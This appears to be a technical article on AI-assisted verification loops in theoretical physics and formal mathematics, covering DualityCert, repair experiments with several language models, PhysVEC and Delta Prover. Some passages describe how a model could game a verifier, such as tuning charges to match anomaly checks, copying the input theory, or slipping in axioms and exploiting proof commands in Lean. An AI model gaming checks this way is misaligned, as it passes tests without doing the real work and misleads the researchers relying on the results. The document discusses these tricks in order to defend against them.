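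The R-charge describes how a field behaves under the R-symmetry, which treats a particle and its partner differently. If the boson has charge R, its fermion partner has charge R − 1. The gauginos, the fermion partners of the gluons, have charge 1. DualityCert computes four families of conditions from these data.

- **Anomalies.** An anomaly is a number, calculated from the charges of the fermions, that measures how quantum effects obstruct a symmetry. An anomaly of the gauge symmetry itself makes a theory inconsistent, and one that mixes the gauge symmetry with the R-symmetry means that the R-symmetry does not exist in the quantum theory. Both must be zero. A 't Hooft anomaly involves only global symmetries and need not be zero, but its value is the same at all energies, so it must be equal in dual theories.
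- **Superpotential.** The colours in every term must cancel, and the R-charges of the fields in every term must add up to 2.
- **Central charge.** The number a, which roughly measures how many degrees of freedom a scale-invariant theory has, must agree.
- **Chiral ring.** Some composite operators are protected by supersymmetry, and the chiral ring consists of these operators together with the relations between them. DualityCert counts a limited set of them in each theory and compares the counts.

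For the R-symmetry alone there are two 't Hooft anomalies, the sum of the fermions' R-charges, Tr R, and the sum of their cubes:

Tr R³ = Σ (N² − 1) + Σ d (R − 1)³.

The first sum runs over the gauge groups SU(N) and counts their gauginos. The second runs over the other fields, where d is the number of components of each field. The central charge follows from the same two numbers:

a = (3/32)(3 Tr R³ − Tr R).

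All of these are exact calculations with fractions, so rounding cannot cause a false match, and they need little enough computation to repeat thousands of times.

### The registry and the certificate

DualityCert has a registry of 23 conditions and assigns each condition one of five statuses: CERTIFIED, FAILED, UNKNOWN, NOT APPLICABLE or NOT IMPLEMENTED. It returns a separate ERROR for a claim it cannot read. In Yu's example of a pair that passes, the program evaluates 11 conditions and records the other 12 without evaluating them.

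| Status on the example pair | Conditions |
|---|---|
| CERTIFIED (11) | Type of theory; gauge anomalies, mixed anomalies and superpotential, each in both theories; global symmetries; global anomalies; central charge from the given R-charges; limited chiral ring |
| NOT APPLICABLE (4) | Audit of the low-energy R-charges; central charge after a-maximization; general soundness conditions for scale-invariant theories; superconformal index |
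| NOT IMPLEMENTED (2) | Matching of operators by charge; response to deformations, such as a mass |
| UNKNOWN (6) | Lower bound on operator dimensions; further data on the chiral ring, the space of ground states, the possible couplings, generalized symmetries and other protected quantities |

A claim receives a consistency certificate if at least one condition passes and none fails, even if others are unjudged. The certificate lists the unjudged conditions. If any condition fails, the claim is marked FAILED, and in Yu's repair experiment it goes back to a language model for revision.

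Passing all 11 conditions is weaker evidence for a duality than passing 11 independent tests would be. Six of the conditions test one theory at a time, and many unrelated pairs would pass them. Among the conditions that compare the two theories, matching the central charge a adds no evidence once the global anomalies agree, because a depends only on the anomalies Tr R and Tr R³.

Requiring the superconformal indices of the two theories to match would be a much stronger condition. DualityCert can compute the index as a series up to a limited order, but does so only when the claim includes an explicit request for it.

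### A worked example: three colours and five flavours

In the electric theory each quark field has R-charge (F − N)/F = 2/5, so its fermion has charge −3/5. There are 3 × 5 quark fields and as many antiquark fields, which makes 30 fermions, as well as 8 gauginos with charge 1. Therefore

Tr R = 8 + 30(−3/5) = −10

Tr R³ = 8 + 30(−3/5)³ = 8 − 6.48 = 1.52.

The magnetic theory has 3 gauginos. Its quarks and antiquarks have R-charge N/F = 3/5, which gives 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 fermions with charge −2/5. The 25 M fields have R-charge 4/5, the same as a pair QQ̃, so their fermions have charge −1/5. Here

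Tr R = 3 + 20(−2/5) + 25(−1/5) = −10

Tr R³ = 3 + 20(−2/5)³ + 25(−1/5)³ = 3 − 1.28 − 0.20 = 1.52.

Both anomalies agree, although the two sums have nothing in common term by term. The central charge is 1.365 in both theories.

The R-symmetry must also remain a symmetry in each quantum theory. For n colours and F flavours of quarks with R-charge R, the mixed anomaly is proportional to n + F(R − 1), where the n comes from the gauginos. The anomaly is 3 + 5(−3/5) = 0 in the electric theory and 2 + 5(−2/5) = 0 in the magnetic one. The superpotential Mqq̃ has R-charge 4/5 + 3/5 + 3/5 = 2, as required.

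Matching the operators takes slightly more work. The electric theory has 25 mesons QQ̃ with R-charge 4/5, which correspond to the 25 M fields. The superpotential removes the 25 magnetic mesons qq̃, which have R-charge 6/5 and no counterpart in the electric theory. In the chiral ring, the derivative of W with respect to each field is zero, and the derivative of Mqq̃ with respect to M is qq̃, so qq̃ = 0.

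Suppose now that a language model proposes the wrong magnetic group, SU(3) instead of SU(2), and keeps all the charges. There are then 8 gauginos and 30 quark fermions, so

Tr R³ = 8 + 30(−2/5)³ + 25(−1/5)³ = 8 − 1.92 − 0.20 = 5.88

and Tr R is −9. The mixed anomaly is 3 + 5(−2/5) = 1, so the theory does not even have the R-symmetry that the claim assigns to it. Three conditions fail, but the meson counts still agree.

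Suppose instead that the model gives the correct group and charges but omits the superpotential. The anomalies and the central charge still match, because they depend only on the fields and their charges. The superpotential condition also passes, because there are no terms to violate it. But the comparison of operators fails, because without the superpotential nothing removes the 25 mesons qq̃.

| Quantity | Electric SU(3) | Correct magnetic SU(2) | Magnetic group changed to SU(3) | Magnetic SU(2) without W |
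|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed anomaly (must be 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tr R | −10 | −10 | −9 | −10 |
| Tr R³ | 1.52 | 1.52 | 5.88 | 1.52 |
| Central charge a | 1.365 | 1.365 | 2.498 | 1.365 |
| R-charge of W (must be 2) | No W | 2 | 2 | No W |
| Mesons with R-charge 4/5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Mesons with R-charge 6/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The anomaly test detects the wrong group but not the missing superpotential, while the meson count detects only the missing superpotential. A verifier with just one of these tests would therefore certify one of the two false claims.

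Seiberg's own list of anomalies is longer, with six entries, because the theories have flavour symmetries and a conserved baryon number as well as the R-symmetry. One entry multiplies the square of each fermion's baryon number by its R-charge and sums the results. The electric quarks have baryon number 1, which gives 30 × 1² × (−3/5) = −18. The magnetic quarks have baryon number 3/2, which also gives 20 × (3/2)² × (−2/5) = −18. DualityCert can include such entries if the claim lists the symmetry, but the claims in Yu's benchmark list only the R-symmetry.

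### How wrong claims can pass

DualityCert checks that the claim's R-charges are consistent, but not whether they are the ones the theory has at low energies. Kenneth Intriligator and Brian Wecht showed in 2003 how to find the low-energy R-charges by a-maximization, which selects the consistent assignment with the largest a.

This gap matters in the example without a superpotential. The M fields then interact with nothing, so their R-charge can vary independently of the quarks' charges. Their contribution to the central charge,

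25 × (3/32)[3(R − 1)³ − (R − 1)],

has its maximum at R = 2/3, the value for free fields, and not at the 4/5 in the claim. With 2/3, the magnetic theory has a = 1.473 instead of 1.365, and the central charges no longer match. The central-charge test would therefore have caught the fault by itself if the program had maximized a first. As it is, Yu calls the central charges that DualityCert compares trial values.

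DualityCert's treatment of SU(2) has two more problems. First, an SU(2) theory with an odd number of two-colour fermion fields is inconsistent because of an effect that Edward Witten discovered in 1982, and DualityCert does not check for it. Second, the program applies to SU(2) the cubic anomaly condition meant for larger groups, which compares the number of arrows into a node with the number out of it, weighted by their colours. That anomaly is always zero for SU(2), so the condition only enforces a convention for drawing arrows. A claim fails if four equivalent SU(2) fields are drawn as four outgoing arrows, although the same theory passes with two arrows in and two out. However, a node that satisfies the convention has an even number of two-colour fields, so the convention probably makes up for the missing Witten check in most of the quivers DualityCert reads.

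A wrong claim can also match by coincidence. Brodie, Cho and Intriligator, in *Misleading Anomaly Matchings?* (1998), study theories with gauge group SO(N) and one matter field S, a symmetric N × N matrix whose trace is zero. A natural guess is that at low energies the force confines S and leaves only the free composite fields Tr S², Tr S³ and so on up to Tr Sᴺ. For N = 5, the original theory has 10 gauginos with charge 1 and 14 other fermions with charge −3/7. The proposed low-energy theory has just four fermions, with charges 1/7, 5/7, 9/7 and 13/7. Yet both have

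Tr R = 4 and Tr R³ = 436/49, or about 8.90.

The match is exact for every N. The operators correspond too, since the proposed fields are themselves the basic operators of the original theory.

Despite this, Brodie and colleagues argue that the guess is wrong. If S has a mass, the SO(5) theory has three ground states with unbroken supersymmetry, but the proposed description would have none. The SO(N) theories also have ground states with extra massless particles arbitrarily close to the point where only the composites should remain. DualityCert would not receive this exact case, because the claim concerns confinement instead of a pair of gauge theories, and the program's nodes are SU(N) groups. But it could issue a certificate for a claim with the same kind of coincidence, because a deformation test exposed this error and the registry lists deformation checks as NOT IMPLEMENTED.

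The index also distinguishes the SO(N) theories from their proposed confined descriptions, as Vartanov (2010) found in *On the ISS model of dynamical SUSY breaking*. The paper also considers an SU(2) theory with a single four-component matter field, for which Tr R and Tr R³ again match a confined description exactly, at 7/5 and (7/5)³. When Vartanov expanded the two indices in the product pq of their variables, they differed from the first term, which was 1 for the original theory and −(pq)^(−1/5) for the confined description. The argument assumes that the index keeps its value down to low energies, which Vartanov notes had not been shown.

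In *IR Free or Interacting?* (2005), Intriligator suggested an easier test, which is to compute *a* for each scenario and prefer the one with the larger value. For SO(5), *a* is about 2.13 if the low-energy theory is interacting and 0.08 if it consists of four free fields, so the test favors the interacting theory, as the other arguments do. The rule is a conjecture, so a verifier could use it to flag a claim but not to refute one.

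### How the operator comparison could reject a true duality

*"Non-Perturbative Methods" in Field Theory* says of a scenario in which the 't Hooft anomalies don't match, "it's wrong!" DualityCert's operator comparison is a weaker test. Yu calls it a proxy rather than a physical necessary condition, so a claim can fail it and still be true.

The program counts single-trace operators, which correspond to closed paths through the quiver, and applies the relations that follow from the classical superpotential. The result is not the full chiral ring, because it leaves out baryons, products of several traces, relations that hold only for a particular number of colours, and quantum corrections. If neither theory has colourless fields, the program sorts the operators by length, the number of fields in each. Otherwise it sorts them by R-charge, up to a charge of 2.

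Length is a poor basis for comparison because duality changes it. In the example with three colours and five flavours, the meson QQ̃ has length 2, but the corresponding field M has length 1. The counts at each length therefore disagree, as this table shows.

| Sorted by | Electric mesons | Magnetic mesons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 of length 2 | 25 of length 1 | False mismatch |
| R-charge | 25 of charge 4/5 | 25 of charge 4/5 | Match |

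DualityCert avoids this mistake here because M is colourless and the program switches to R-charge. But in a quiver with several gauge groups, the new meson fields often have colours. Suppose arrows run from node A to node B, from B to C and from C back to A, and a physicist applies the duality at B. The two arrows through B combine into a meson arrow from A to C, so the closed path of length 3 becomes one of length 2. If neither theory has a colourless field, a comparison by length could find a difference between two theories that are dual.

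Quantum effects can change the relations between operators, so sorting by R-charge does not solve every problem. In the electric theory, the 25 mesons form a 5 × 5 matrix, the product of a 5 × 3 matrix of quarks and a 3 × 5 matrix of antiquarks. Its rank is at most 3, so the determinant of every 4 × 4 block is zero. In the classical magnetic theory, the entries of M are independent fields, and nothing forces these determinants to vanish. A purely classical comparison would therefore find 25 relations in the electric theory that are missing from the magnetic one. Seiberg shows that this analysis is incorrect because large values of M give masses to the magnetic quarks, and the strong interactions of the remaining theory restore the missing relations.

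DualityCert does not encounter these relations, because they involve products of four mesons with a total R-charge of 16/5, well above its limit. Raising the limit and adding products of traces would make the comparison more complete, but the program would then reject a correct duality unless it also included quantum corrections. A related duality with an extra matter field has the same difficulty. Huang, Ren and Wang write that David Kutasov, Adam Schwimmer and Seiberg needed quantum relations to reconcile its two chiral rings.

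Yu's benchmark cannot show how often false rejections happen. Yu built it by applying the duality to a node of a known theory and keeping the resulting pair only if DualityCert certified it, so any true dual that the proxy rejected would have been left out. A FAILED operator comparison is therefore a reason to examine the claim more closely, whereas an anomaly mismatch is enough to discard it, provided the anomalies were computed correctly for symmetries that the two theories actually share.

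### Other areas with similar tests

Yu sees DualityCert as the first part of a possible larger program, QFTCert, with a verifier for each area of theoretical physics that has sharp consistency conditions. The nearest candidates are other dualities: triality in two dimensions, mirror symmetry in three and S-duality in four. Yu also suggests the conformal bootstrap, which constrains scale-invariant theories by requiring that different ways of calculating the same quantity agree, and scattering amplitudes, which must reduce to simpler amplitudes in certain limits. Other suggestions include anomaly cancellation in string theory and inequalities for quantum entanglement. The release includes none of these verifiers, and specialists would have to decide which conditions a claim in their area implies.

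The tests available for a claimed duality can become stronger over time, as they have for S-duality. It predicts that a highly supersymmetric theory with gauge group SO(2n + 1) is equivalent to one with the group USp(2n). Physicists first compared the indices of the two theories by expanding them in series, which tests a limited number of terms for particular values of n. Kulanthaivelu then checked and presented a proof that the indices are equal for every n when they are simplified by leaving out the variable that tracks flavour. The proof was based on an argument generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Huang, Ren and Wang have since proved the equality for every n with the flavour variable included. Their theorem concerns the integrals that define the indices and holds whether or not S-duality is true.

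## How well models repair claims that fail

When DualityCert rejects a claim, a language model can revise the claim and submit it again. Yu measured how often these revisions succeed, using 145 claims with deliberate faults. Yu preregistered the experiment, fixing the comparisons and statistical analysis before collecting the results to be analyzed.

### The 145 broken claims

Each claim is one of the certified pairs described earlier, with a single fault in the magnetic theory. The pairs come from six families of quivers known from string theory.

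| Fault | Claims | Conditions that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing superpotential term | 38 | Operator comparison |
| Wrong sign on one superpotential coefficient | 13 | Operator comparison |
| Shifted R-charges (for example, by −1/3) | 52 | Superpotential, anomalies, central charge |
| One colour too many or too few in a gauge group | 42 | Anomalies, central charge |

A missing term or a wrong sign does not change any charges, so the operator comparison is the only test that such a claim can fail. These 51 claims therefore count as broken only because they failed a test that can also reject true dualities.

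Yu kept a faulty pair only if DualityCert rejected it and certified the original pair. Every claim in the benchmark therefore needs a repair and has at least one that DualityCert would certify. Yu removed 79 candidates, 27 because they were duplicates and 52 because DualityCert's verdict was not the one Yu expected. The benchmark contains only faults that DualityCert can detect, since a fault it misses would never trigger a repair.

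### Five ways to use the verifier

In each round, the model receives the electric theory, the current magnetic theory and any feedback. It must either return a complete new magnetic theory in the fixed format or abstain. Yu compared five policies.

- With a single attempt, the model gets no feedback and no second chance.
- With plain retry, it has up to five rounds, and the feedback states only that the claim failed and asks for a different edit.
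- With named failures, it also has up to five rounds, but the feedback lists each failed condition and its category, such as "global anomaly matching (category: anomaly)".
- With masked names, the list has the same length and layout, but neutral labels such as "obligation-1" replace the names, so the model learns how many conditions failed but not which.
- With resampling, the model makes up to eleven independent attempts at the original broken claim, and the verifier keeps the first that passes. The model never sees an earlier attempt.

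Resampling allows more attempts than the other policies, so Yu also evaluated a combined policy with the same limit of eleven attempts. It consists of a single attempt, then up to five rounds of plain retry, then up to five rounds with named failures, stopping at the first success. Yu calculated its results from the stored outcomes of those three policies, without new model calls.

### Safeguards against gaming the verifier

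A model that sees a verifier's feedback may learn to satisfy the tests without fixing the physics. Yu took three precautions against this.

The model never receives the numbers the verifier computes. If it did, it could adjust the R-charges until Tr R³ agreed and leave a wrong gauge group uncorrected, much as a model could fit the pendulum formula to a single angle.

The program also rejects an exact copy of the electric theory. Every theory is equivalent to itself, so a copy would pass every comparison without repairing anything. As Yu describes it, though, the rule covers only verbatim copies, so it would miss a copy with renamed fields, which would be the same theory and should also pass the comparisons.

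DualityCert tests 111 of the 145 claims more strictly at the end than during the rounds. These claims contain no colourless fields, so DualityCert sorts their operators by length. It compares operators of up to three fields during the rounds and up to five in the final test, whose outcome the model never receives. The two tests are identical for the other 34 claims, which contain colourless fields, so only the withheld numbers and the rule against copying protect the result.

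Programmers hold back test cases for the same reason. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) notes that a program can pass a set of public examples and still fail a case its author has not seen.

### Successes and failures

Yu ran every policy three times on each of the 145 claims, which gives 435 trials per policy for each model. The main experiment used DeepSeek-chat and Qwen-plus. Yu later added MiniMax-M2.5 under a separate preregistered plan.

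| Policy | Most attempts allowed | DeepSeek-chat | Qwen-plus | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 36 (8.3%) | 30 (6.9%) | 51 (11.7%) |
| Plain retry | 5 | 72 (16.6%) | 61 (14.0%) | 101 (23.2%) |
| Named failures | 5 | 64 (14.7%) | 99 (22.8%) | 113 (26.0%) |
| Masked names | 5 | 64 (14.7%) | 71 (16.3%) | 116 (26.7%) |
| Resampling | 11 | 182 (41.8%) | 74 (17.0%) | 235 (54.0%) |

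A success in this table means only that the revised pair received a consistency certificate, so the two theories may still not be dual. The model also does not have to restore the theory that Yu started from, since any certified magnetic theory counts.

The 435 trials are not independent, because the same 145 claims recur and a hard claim tends to fail every time. Yu's estimates allow for this. The next table gives the differences in success rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

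| Comparison | DeepSeek-chat | Qwen-plus | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry minus single attempt | +8.3 (3.8 to 12.8) | +7.1 (3.2 to 11.1) | +11.5 (5.9 to 17.1) |
| Named failures minus plain retry | −1.8 (−6.6 to 3.0) | +8.7 (3.8 to 13.7) | +2.8 (−2.0 to 7.5) |
| Named failures minus masked names | 0.0 (−4.6 to 4.6) | +6.4 (2.2 to 10.7) | −0.7 (−5.3 to 3.9) |
| Combined policy minus resampling | −10.3 (−16.2 to −4.5) | +14.7 (8.4 to 21.0) | −9.0 (−15.2 to −2.7) |

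All three models improved with plain retry. Only Qwen-plus clearly benefited from being told which conditions had failed. For the other two, the intervals are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

Even for Qwen-plus, the benefit of naming the failures is less certain than the benefit of retrying. Feedback that named the failures produced 28 more successes over the three runs than feedback that masked the names, but 15 of those came from one run in which the masked policy did unusually badly. Much of the advantage over plain retry came from claims with the wrong number of colours, where successes rose from 14 to 35 out of 126. With DeepSeek-chat, repairs of shifted R-charges fell from 32 to 18 out of 156 when the feedback named the failures. Yu draws no conclusions from these breakdowns because the plan included no hypothesis about them.

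### Why the best policy differed between models

When both were limited to eleven attempts, resampling beat the combined policy on DeepSeek-chat and MiniMax-M2.5 but lost to it on Qwen-plus. The reversal between the two main models, DeepSeek-chat and Qwen-plus, comes almost entirely from resampling, which succeeded 182 times with DeepSeek-chat and 74 times with Qwen-plus. The combined policy succeeded about 137 times with DeepSeek-chat and 138 times with Qwen-plus, based on adding the estimated differences between the policies to the resampling counts.

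A simple calculation suggests why. If all claims were equally hard, eleven independent attempts with an 8.3% chance each would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.083)¹¹ ≈ 61%.

DeepSeek-chat reached 42%. Qwen-plus reached only 17%, although the same calculation gives 54%. Its successes must be concentrated on a few claims, and it probably kept making similar mistakes on the rest. Feedback could help such a model by pushing it away from an answer it would otherwise repeat. This is only a possible explanation, since Yu points out that the two policies differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't identify the cause.

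One of the rules also favours resampling. Under the policies with several rounds, the first malformed reply or abstention ends the attempt to repair that claim, whereas under resampling the program ignores such a reply and draws again. Malformed replies ended 35% of DeepSeek-chat's trials with named failures, 32% of Qwen-plus's and 45% of MiniMax-M2.5's. A repair loop that asked again after a malformed reply might do noticeably better.

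Experiments in programming have also found that whether repair works better than independent sampling depends on the model. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair with five independent samples on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The weakest of its four models, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 79.9% with independent samples and 76.8% with repair. For the three stronger models, repair did as well or better. The independent samples also used a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

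### Two faults, and stronger models

The repair rate fell almost to zero when Yu put two faults into each claim. Yu tested DeepSeek-chat on 120 such claims in two exploratory campaigns, with one run per policy.

| Policy | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 7 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Plain retry | 8 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| Named failures | 5 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| More detailed feedback | 2 of 120 | Not run |

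When a claim has two faults, a model can repair one correctly and still get a failing result. Neither campaign included resampling, the best policy for DeepSeek-chat on single faults, so these figures may understate what the model could do. They still suggest that repair may work poorly on real research claims, which can contain many errors at once.

Yu's results are better evidence about how to compare policies than about what AI can repair, because none of the three models was among the strongest of late 2026 and the setup gave them little room to work. The reply format limited the explanation to 300 characters, and the average reply from DeepSeek-chat and Qwen-plus was only about 730 tokens (words or parts of words), including the complete revised theory. MiniMax-M2.5's provider did not allow users to switch off its reasoning mode, so it averaged about 3,400 tokens, and it had the highest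 success rate under every policy. Other differences between the models may explain its higher success rate, but a current model with time to calculate the anomalies might repair many more of the claims.

### A loop for simulation programs

DualityCert tests a short description of two theories, whereas PhysVEC, the system in *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, has to repair whole programs. Its benchmark has 100 tasks drawn from 21 published articles. Each task is to write a program that reproduces a particular result. The tasks use four established software packages for simulating many interacting quantum particles.

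A program can run without producing an error message and still simulate the wrong system. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote two such programs when asked to calculate how electron spins are correlated on two coupled chains. With an ordinary loop that runs the program and returns any error message, the model wrote hopping terms that made the Hamiltonian non-Hermitian, so the program did not describe a valid physical system. When the model could also look up the software's documentation, it used the wrong number of particles.

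PhysVEC therefore separates the two kinds of test. An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools, writes the program as a set of small functions, for instance one that defines the lattice and another that builds the Hamiltonian. A programming verifier then runs two sorts of test:

- A unit test runs one function together with reference functions that already work, so any error must come from the function under test or from the way the verifier calls it.
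- An integration test adds the functions one at a time in their original order. It can expose two functions that work separately but not together, such as a lattice and a starting state that use different names for the same particles.

The verifier collects all the errors, looks up the relevant documentation and corrects the program. It repeats this up to eight times. An ordinary loop usually returns only the first error in each round, so it takes longer to find the rest.

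Once the program runs, a physics verifier applies three more tests. It compares the program with an expert-written checklist covering the physical system, the method and the parameters. It then runs the program in special cases with known answers, and finally increases the numerical precision until the result stops changing.

One published example is a program that simulates 40 electrons on 200 sites in a trap. The electrons hop between neighbouring sites with strength t and interact with strength U when two share a site. One special case used to test the program has two sites, two electrons of opposite spin, t = 1, U = 0 and no trap. A single electron on these two sites can have energy −1 or +1. Both electrons can take the lower value because their spins differ, so the lowest total energy is −2. The program passes if its answer is within 5% of −2.

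This case can reveal an error in the hopping terms but not in the interaction or the trap, because both of those are zero. In the actual run, which used Qwen3-Max, the trap's depth was wrong, and comparison with the experts' checklist exposed the mistake. The verifier corrected it, and the program then passed all six special cases. The verifier raised the number of optimization sweeps from 40 to 80, judged that the energy had converged, and produced a graph almost identical to the published one.

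With the ordinary loop, generally fewer than half of the programs ran, and access to documentation rarely raised the share above three quarters. PhysVEC got more programs to run than either version of the loop for all four models tested. The evidence on whether the physics was correct is much more limited, because that test required so much computation that it covered only five tasks. PhysVEC completed more of them than the ordinary loops did, but with so few tasks, a single one changes the completion rate by 20 percentage points.

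The comparison also does not show how much of the gain comes from the tests themselves. PhysVEC used far more tokens than the ordinary loops, and the experiment did not include a policy like Yu's resampling that used the same token budget for fresh attempts. Experts also wrote a checklist and a set of special cases for each task, which adds human labour.

PhysVEC also lacks one of DualityCert's safeguards. Its physics verifier has access to the expected answer in each special case and also edits the program, so it could in principle adjust the program to match those answers. The benchmark includes a separate final comparison with the published graph, but new research would have no such graph.

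### Splitting a theorem and redrawing the plan

*Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Delta Prover, a repair loop for proofs in Lean. It uses Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training.

Delta Prover first prompts a model for a complete proof. If Lean rejects it, the next prompt includes the failed proof, Lean's error message and the goals still open at that point. If the model used an unknown theorem name, the program also searches Lean's mathematical library for similar names. In one case the model wrote a name ending in "Icc", and the search found the correct theorem, whose name ended in "Ico".

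Many repairs concern Lean's language rather than the mathematics. In one proof, the model had to get from 2(a + b)/2 = 54/2 to a + b = 27. It first used a cancellation theorem with the wrong arguments. It then tried Lean's general simplifier, which reduced the left-hand side but not 54/2. On the third attempt it added a command for numerical arithmetic, and Lean accepted the step.

If direct repair fails, Delta Prover splits the theorem.

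1. The model writes an informal proof plan and translates it into a formal sketch, in which every intermediate statement has a placeholder for its proof.
2. Lean checks the sketch, and the program extracts each intermediate statement as a separate sub-problem.
3. The model tries to prove each sub-problem with the repair loop.
4. If some remain unsolved, the model receives a list of them and redraws the sketch.
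5. When every sub-problem has a proof, the program assembles the pieces into a proof of the original theorem.

The cycle of redrawing and solving continues until the proof is complete or the limit on attempts runs out.

A problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how a sketch can divide the work. It asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers such that

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

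for all a and b. Let c = f(0). Setting a = 0 gives c + 2f(b) = f(f(b)), and setting b = 0 gives f(2a) + 2c = f(f(a)). Together they imply f(2a) = 2f(a) − c. Setting b = 1 in the original equation and using these results gives

f(a + 1) = f(a) + f(1) − c.

The function therefore changes by the same amount at every step, so f(a) = ma + c for some constant m. Substituting this into c + 2f(b) = f(f(b)) gives

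2mb + 3c = m²b + mc + c.

This must hold for every b, so m² = 2m and 2c = mc. Either m = 0 and c = 0, or m = 2 and c can be any integer. The solutions are f(a) = 0 and f(a) = 2a + c.

A person can follow this proof in a few lines, but Delta Prover's sketch split it into 83 sub-problems, with separate ones for small substitutions and rearrangements and for induction over the positive and the negative integers. The sub-problems needed 332 model calls in total, about four each, whereas repair without splitting failed after 1,024 calls. This is one problem, which Zhou and colleagues chose because earlier systems had failed on it, so the reduction in calls may not be typical.

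Delta Prover solved 95.9% of the 244 problems in miniF2F-test, a standard collection of competition-style mathematics in Lean. The Gemini model it uses solved 49.1% through independent attempts with the same budget of 16,384. Zhou and colleagues also tested repair without splitting. With 1,024 calls per problem, the success rate generally rose as they spent more of the calls repairing existing proofs instead of starting new ones.

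### Conflicting evidence on repair in Lean

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) found no such advantage. It compared repair, in which a model sees a failed Lean proof and the correct error message, with a fresh start, in which it sees neither. In the one-step test, a Qwen model solved 40 of 167 problems by repair and 45 from a fresh start. DeepSeek-Prover, a model specialized in formal proofs, solved 12 of 137 by repair and 34 from a fresh start.

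Fresh starts also succeeded more often than repair in longer runs. On 11 problems, with ten runs of up to 64 attempts each, the Qwen model succeeded in 44.5% of repair runs and 62.8% of runs with fresh starts. The 95% interval for the difference ranges from 41.8 points in favour of fresh starts to 5.3 points in favour of repair, so this result alone is inconclusive. On its own set of 11 problems, DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of repair runs and 75.3% of runs with fresh starts.

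Counting attempts also understates how much computation repair takes, because each new prompt has to include the history of earlier failures. The Qwen model read about 9,100 tokens per repair attempt and 115 per fresh start. Zhou and colleagues set their budgets in model calls, which makes repair look more efficient than a token budget would.

The two papers used different models, so a difference in ability could explain the disagreement. The content of the feedback may also matter. Delta Prover adds theorems from the library to Lean's error message, which gives the model possible replacements for the mistake. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested this idea in TextWorld, a text-based game environment. When a plan contained an invalid command, listing the commands allowed at that point helped the model much more than a bare error message. Pointing out the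 location of the error without listing alternatives was not enough.

Yu's feedback names the failure but doesn't say where the error is or suggest alternatives, which may be why it helped only one model out of three. In physics, more informative feedback could let a model pass a condition without repairing the claim. If DualityCert listed the R-charges that would satisfy its anomaly conditions, a model could copy them and pass those conditions even if the theories were not dual. Lean avoids this risk because a model that copies a theorem name from its library still has to produce a proof that the kernel accepts.

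### What it means when a loop stops

Any repair loop can run out of budget and stop, leaving the claim unsettled. If the loop stops because the claim passed, that guarantees only what the final test establishes.

In DualityCert, a pass means that no condition in the final test failed. Repeated attempts can make a pass weaker evidence that the claim is right, because they give wrong answers more chances to pass. Suppose a model tries to repair 1,000 easy claims and 1,000 hard ones. Each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a correct repair on an easy claim and a 0.5% chance on a hard one. Each attempt also has a 2% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes, whether the claim is easy or hard.

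| Attempts allowed | Claims that pass | Correct repairs among them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 | 205 | 84% |
| Up to 11 | 1,178 | 899 | 76% |

The extra attempts produce many more correct repairs. But most of the easy claims pass early, so the later passes come increasingly from hard claims, where false passes outnumber correct repairs. These rates are invented. The real share of false passes among DualityCert's certificates would depend on the model and the faults, and measuring it would require stronger tests of the certified pairs, such as the superconformal index.

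PhysVEC's programming loop stops when the program runs without an error, which doesn't guarantee that the physics is right. Its physics loop stops when a language model finds no violation of the checklist and the program gives the expected answers in the special cases. The last test then shows that more precision hardly changes the result. A program with the wrong Hamiltonian can converge just as well as one with the right Hamiltonian, so this test can't make up for a gap in the checklist or the special cases.

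The paper argues that each test removes some of the remaining wrong programs, so their number falls exponentially as tests accumulate. This holds only if each new test removes programs that the earlier ones missed. For example, a second special case without a trap would not help find a wrong trap depth.

Delta Prover stops when the kernel accepts the assembled proof, which is a much stronger condition than DualityCert's. Acceptance means that the formal theorem follows from its assumptions, however many attempts came before. A bad plan can waste calls but doesn't weaken this guarantee. Unlike with DualityCert, extra attempts are therefore safe as long as the formal theorem matches the original problem.

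Even then, the program has to check for more than error messages. Lean reports a placeholder for a missing proof as a warning, not an error, so the program must also check that the final proof contains no placeholders. Reservoir's page on the tool *SafeVerify* lists other ways to get past a simple check. A submission might add an axiom that assumes the result, alter the environment in which Lean runs, or exploit a faulty proof command. SafeVerify guards against these by checking that the submission matches the specified theorem.

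## GPT-5.2's formula for gluon scattering

A model can also propose a formula for infinitely many cases after seeing only a few. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) presents such a formula for collisions of gluons. Physicists had calculated the cases with three to six gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their results and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, and another OpenAI model then proved it.

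### Tree amplitudes and the argument that they vanish

A scattering amplitude is a number, usually complex, whose squared magnitude gives the probability of a particular collision. Physicists calculate it by adding up Feynman diagrams, each representing one way for the incoming particles to become the outgoing ones. A tree amplitude includes only the diagrams without closed loops, which give the first approximation. The number of these diagrams still grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons.

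Every gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on which way it spins around its direction of motion. Because gluons carry colour, theorists split the amplitude into parts, one for each order in which the gluons can be arranged around a circle. The formulas below are all for these colour-ordered parts.

A long sum of diagrams can have a very short answer. For two gluons r and s of negative helicity and any number of positive ones, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found in 1986 that the amplitude is proportional to

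⟨rs⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩…⟨n1⟩).

The symbols ⟨ij⟩ and [ij] stand for two numbers that describe a pair of massless particles. Their product is the square of the pair's total momentum.

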